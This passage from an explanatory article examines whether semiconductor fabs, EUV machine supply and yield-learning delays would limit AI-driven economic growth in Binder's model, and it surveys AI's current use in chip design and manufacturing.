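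But someone has to commit the money two years ahead, which cautious chipmakers and toolmakers have often declined to do. The calculation also assumes that more spending produces more fabs. With fixed production methods, an industry that can't grow can stop the rest of the economy from growing, even if it accounts for a small share of costs. In the two-product example, extra machines would not help if the economy could not make more chips.

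The data are too coarse to settle the matter. Binder acknowledged that he had not examined chips in detail and that a larger sector could hide a bottleneck. The main model has 398 industries, but its figures for capital per dollar of output are averages for only about 70 broader groups. A leading-edge fab therefore gets the same figure as electronics manufacturing in general.

A rough example suggests how misleading that could be. If a $20 billion fab sells 25,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each, it has $3.33 of capital for every dollar of yearly sales. An economy made up entirely of such fabs could grow by no more than 30% a year, even if nothing wore out and materials were free. The tables also date from 2017, before chipmakers used EUV machines in volume, and the model treats the United States as a closed economy, although its most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan and the EUV machines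 come from the Netherlands.

#### How many chips would the robots need?

By Binder's figures, one eight-GPU server replaces about 130 workers. Replacing all of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States would take 1.2 million servers, or about 10 million H100s. The world already has about 40 million H100-equivalents. If each hour of work needed ten times as much computing, replacing them would take 100 million H100-equivalents, which the world would reach in about a year at the recent rate of growth.

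So chips might not limit the early stages. But this result depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and it assumes peak speeds that chips rarely reach. If AI needed 1,000 times as much computing, the country would need 10 billion H100s, and fabs would become the main limit. Binder concedes that this could seriously slow growth, though he expects efficiency to improve quickly.

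Chips could keep pace with growth at first and become a bottleneck later, unless newer EUV machines printed far more wafers each. If ASML follows its plans up to 2028 and then makes 110 machines a year, the stock of EUV machines would more than double over four years, from 365 to 780 by the end of 2030. Doubling it again in 2.3 years would require about 340 new machines a year. Even the first doubling would be out of reach if it had to happen in a single year, since ASML would have to deliver 365 machines in 2027 and plans about 85.

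### Can AI shorten a fab's timetable?

Much of the argument is about which delays intelligence can remove. AI could draft permits, plan construction and train technicians, and robots could install tools at night. AI would have more trouble improving yields. A wafer passes through more than 1,000 steps that affect one another in ways nobody can fully simulate, and some faults appear only in volume production, so engineers have to run real wafers, wait about three months, change something and try again.

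If a chipmaking process needs eight rounds of experiments, and each round takes the three months needed to make a wafer, learning takes two years, however quickly AI analyses the results. AI could probably reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments and running more of them in parallel. Four rounds would take one year, or four months if a wafer took one month instead of three. Better scheduling can shorten the time wafers spend waiting between machines, but not the time the chemical reactions take.

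This objection is stronger for new processes than for copies of old ones. Binder holds technology fixed, so most new fabs in his model could copy a fab that already works. But AI companies would probably also want better chips, and each new process would start another round of learning.

Reliability tests also take time, because some faults appear only after chips or tools have run for weeks or months. Growth can still be very fast with a delay of this length. In the table above, a three-month delay lowers the growth rate from 0.8 to 0.68, and output doubles in about a year. The same delay would slow a faster economy more, lowering its rate from 1.6 to 1.19.

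Lead times may also increase with scale. Epoch AI estimates that they grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. If a tenfold expansion raised the delay from two years to three, growth in the one-product economy would fall from 0.38 to 0.31. But building ten fabs need not take longer than building one if there are ten times as many builders and toolmakers. Builders and toolmakers are scarce today partly because people take years to train, which would not be a problem for an economy that could manufacture its workers.

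#### Work that machines still can't do

All of these growth rates assume that machines can do every job the industrial economy needs. Binder argues that a few exceptions would limit growth less than one might expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That is a little over four doublings, and by then AI might have learned the remaining tasks.

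The argument works for tasks that most people can learn, but if the missing task were polishing mirrors for EUV machines, former office workers would be little help for years. Judging by history, growth also depends on automating new tasks, as well as on better machines for old ones. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87% of their growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of combined inputs) up to 2023.

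Another objection is that people might not want so much output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, so production could double at least three times before demand became a serious limit.

### What AI already does in chipmaking

AI can help make its own hardware without full automation. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes three feedback loops, in software, chip technology and chip production. AI designs better chips in the technology loop, while AI and robots build more chips in the production loop. Binder's main model covers only the production loop. The technology loop could start sooner because design is mostly cognitive work, and better designs raise the computing power of each wafer without new fabs.

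Chip companies already use AI in both design and manufacturing. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2025), a US trade group, told the US government that companies use AI to design, verify and test chips, to move designs to newer processes, and to help coordinate fab tools across more than 1,000 steps. SIA credits AI with fewer failures and quicker product launches but does not say how large the gains are. Its account is good evidence that companies use these tools, but only weak evidence that production is much faster as a result.

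Some of the gains, such as higher yields, can happen only once. If AI raised a fab's yield from 70% to 80%, the same wafers would provide 14% more working chips. Even a perfect yield would provide only 43% more than a 70% yield. Building fabs and machines faster would raise the growth rate, so AI's effect on toolmakers may matter more in the long run. Any help AI has given toolmakers so far has not ended the shortage, since ASML expects to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028.
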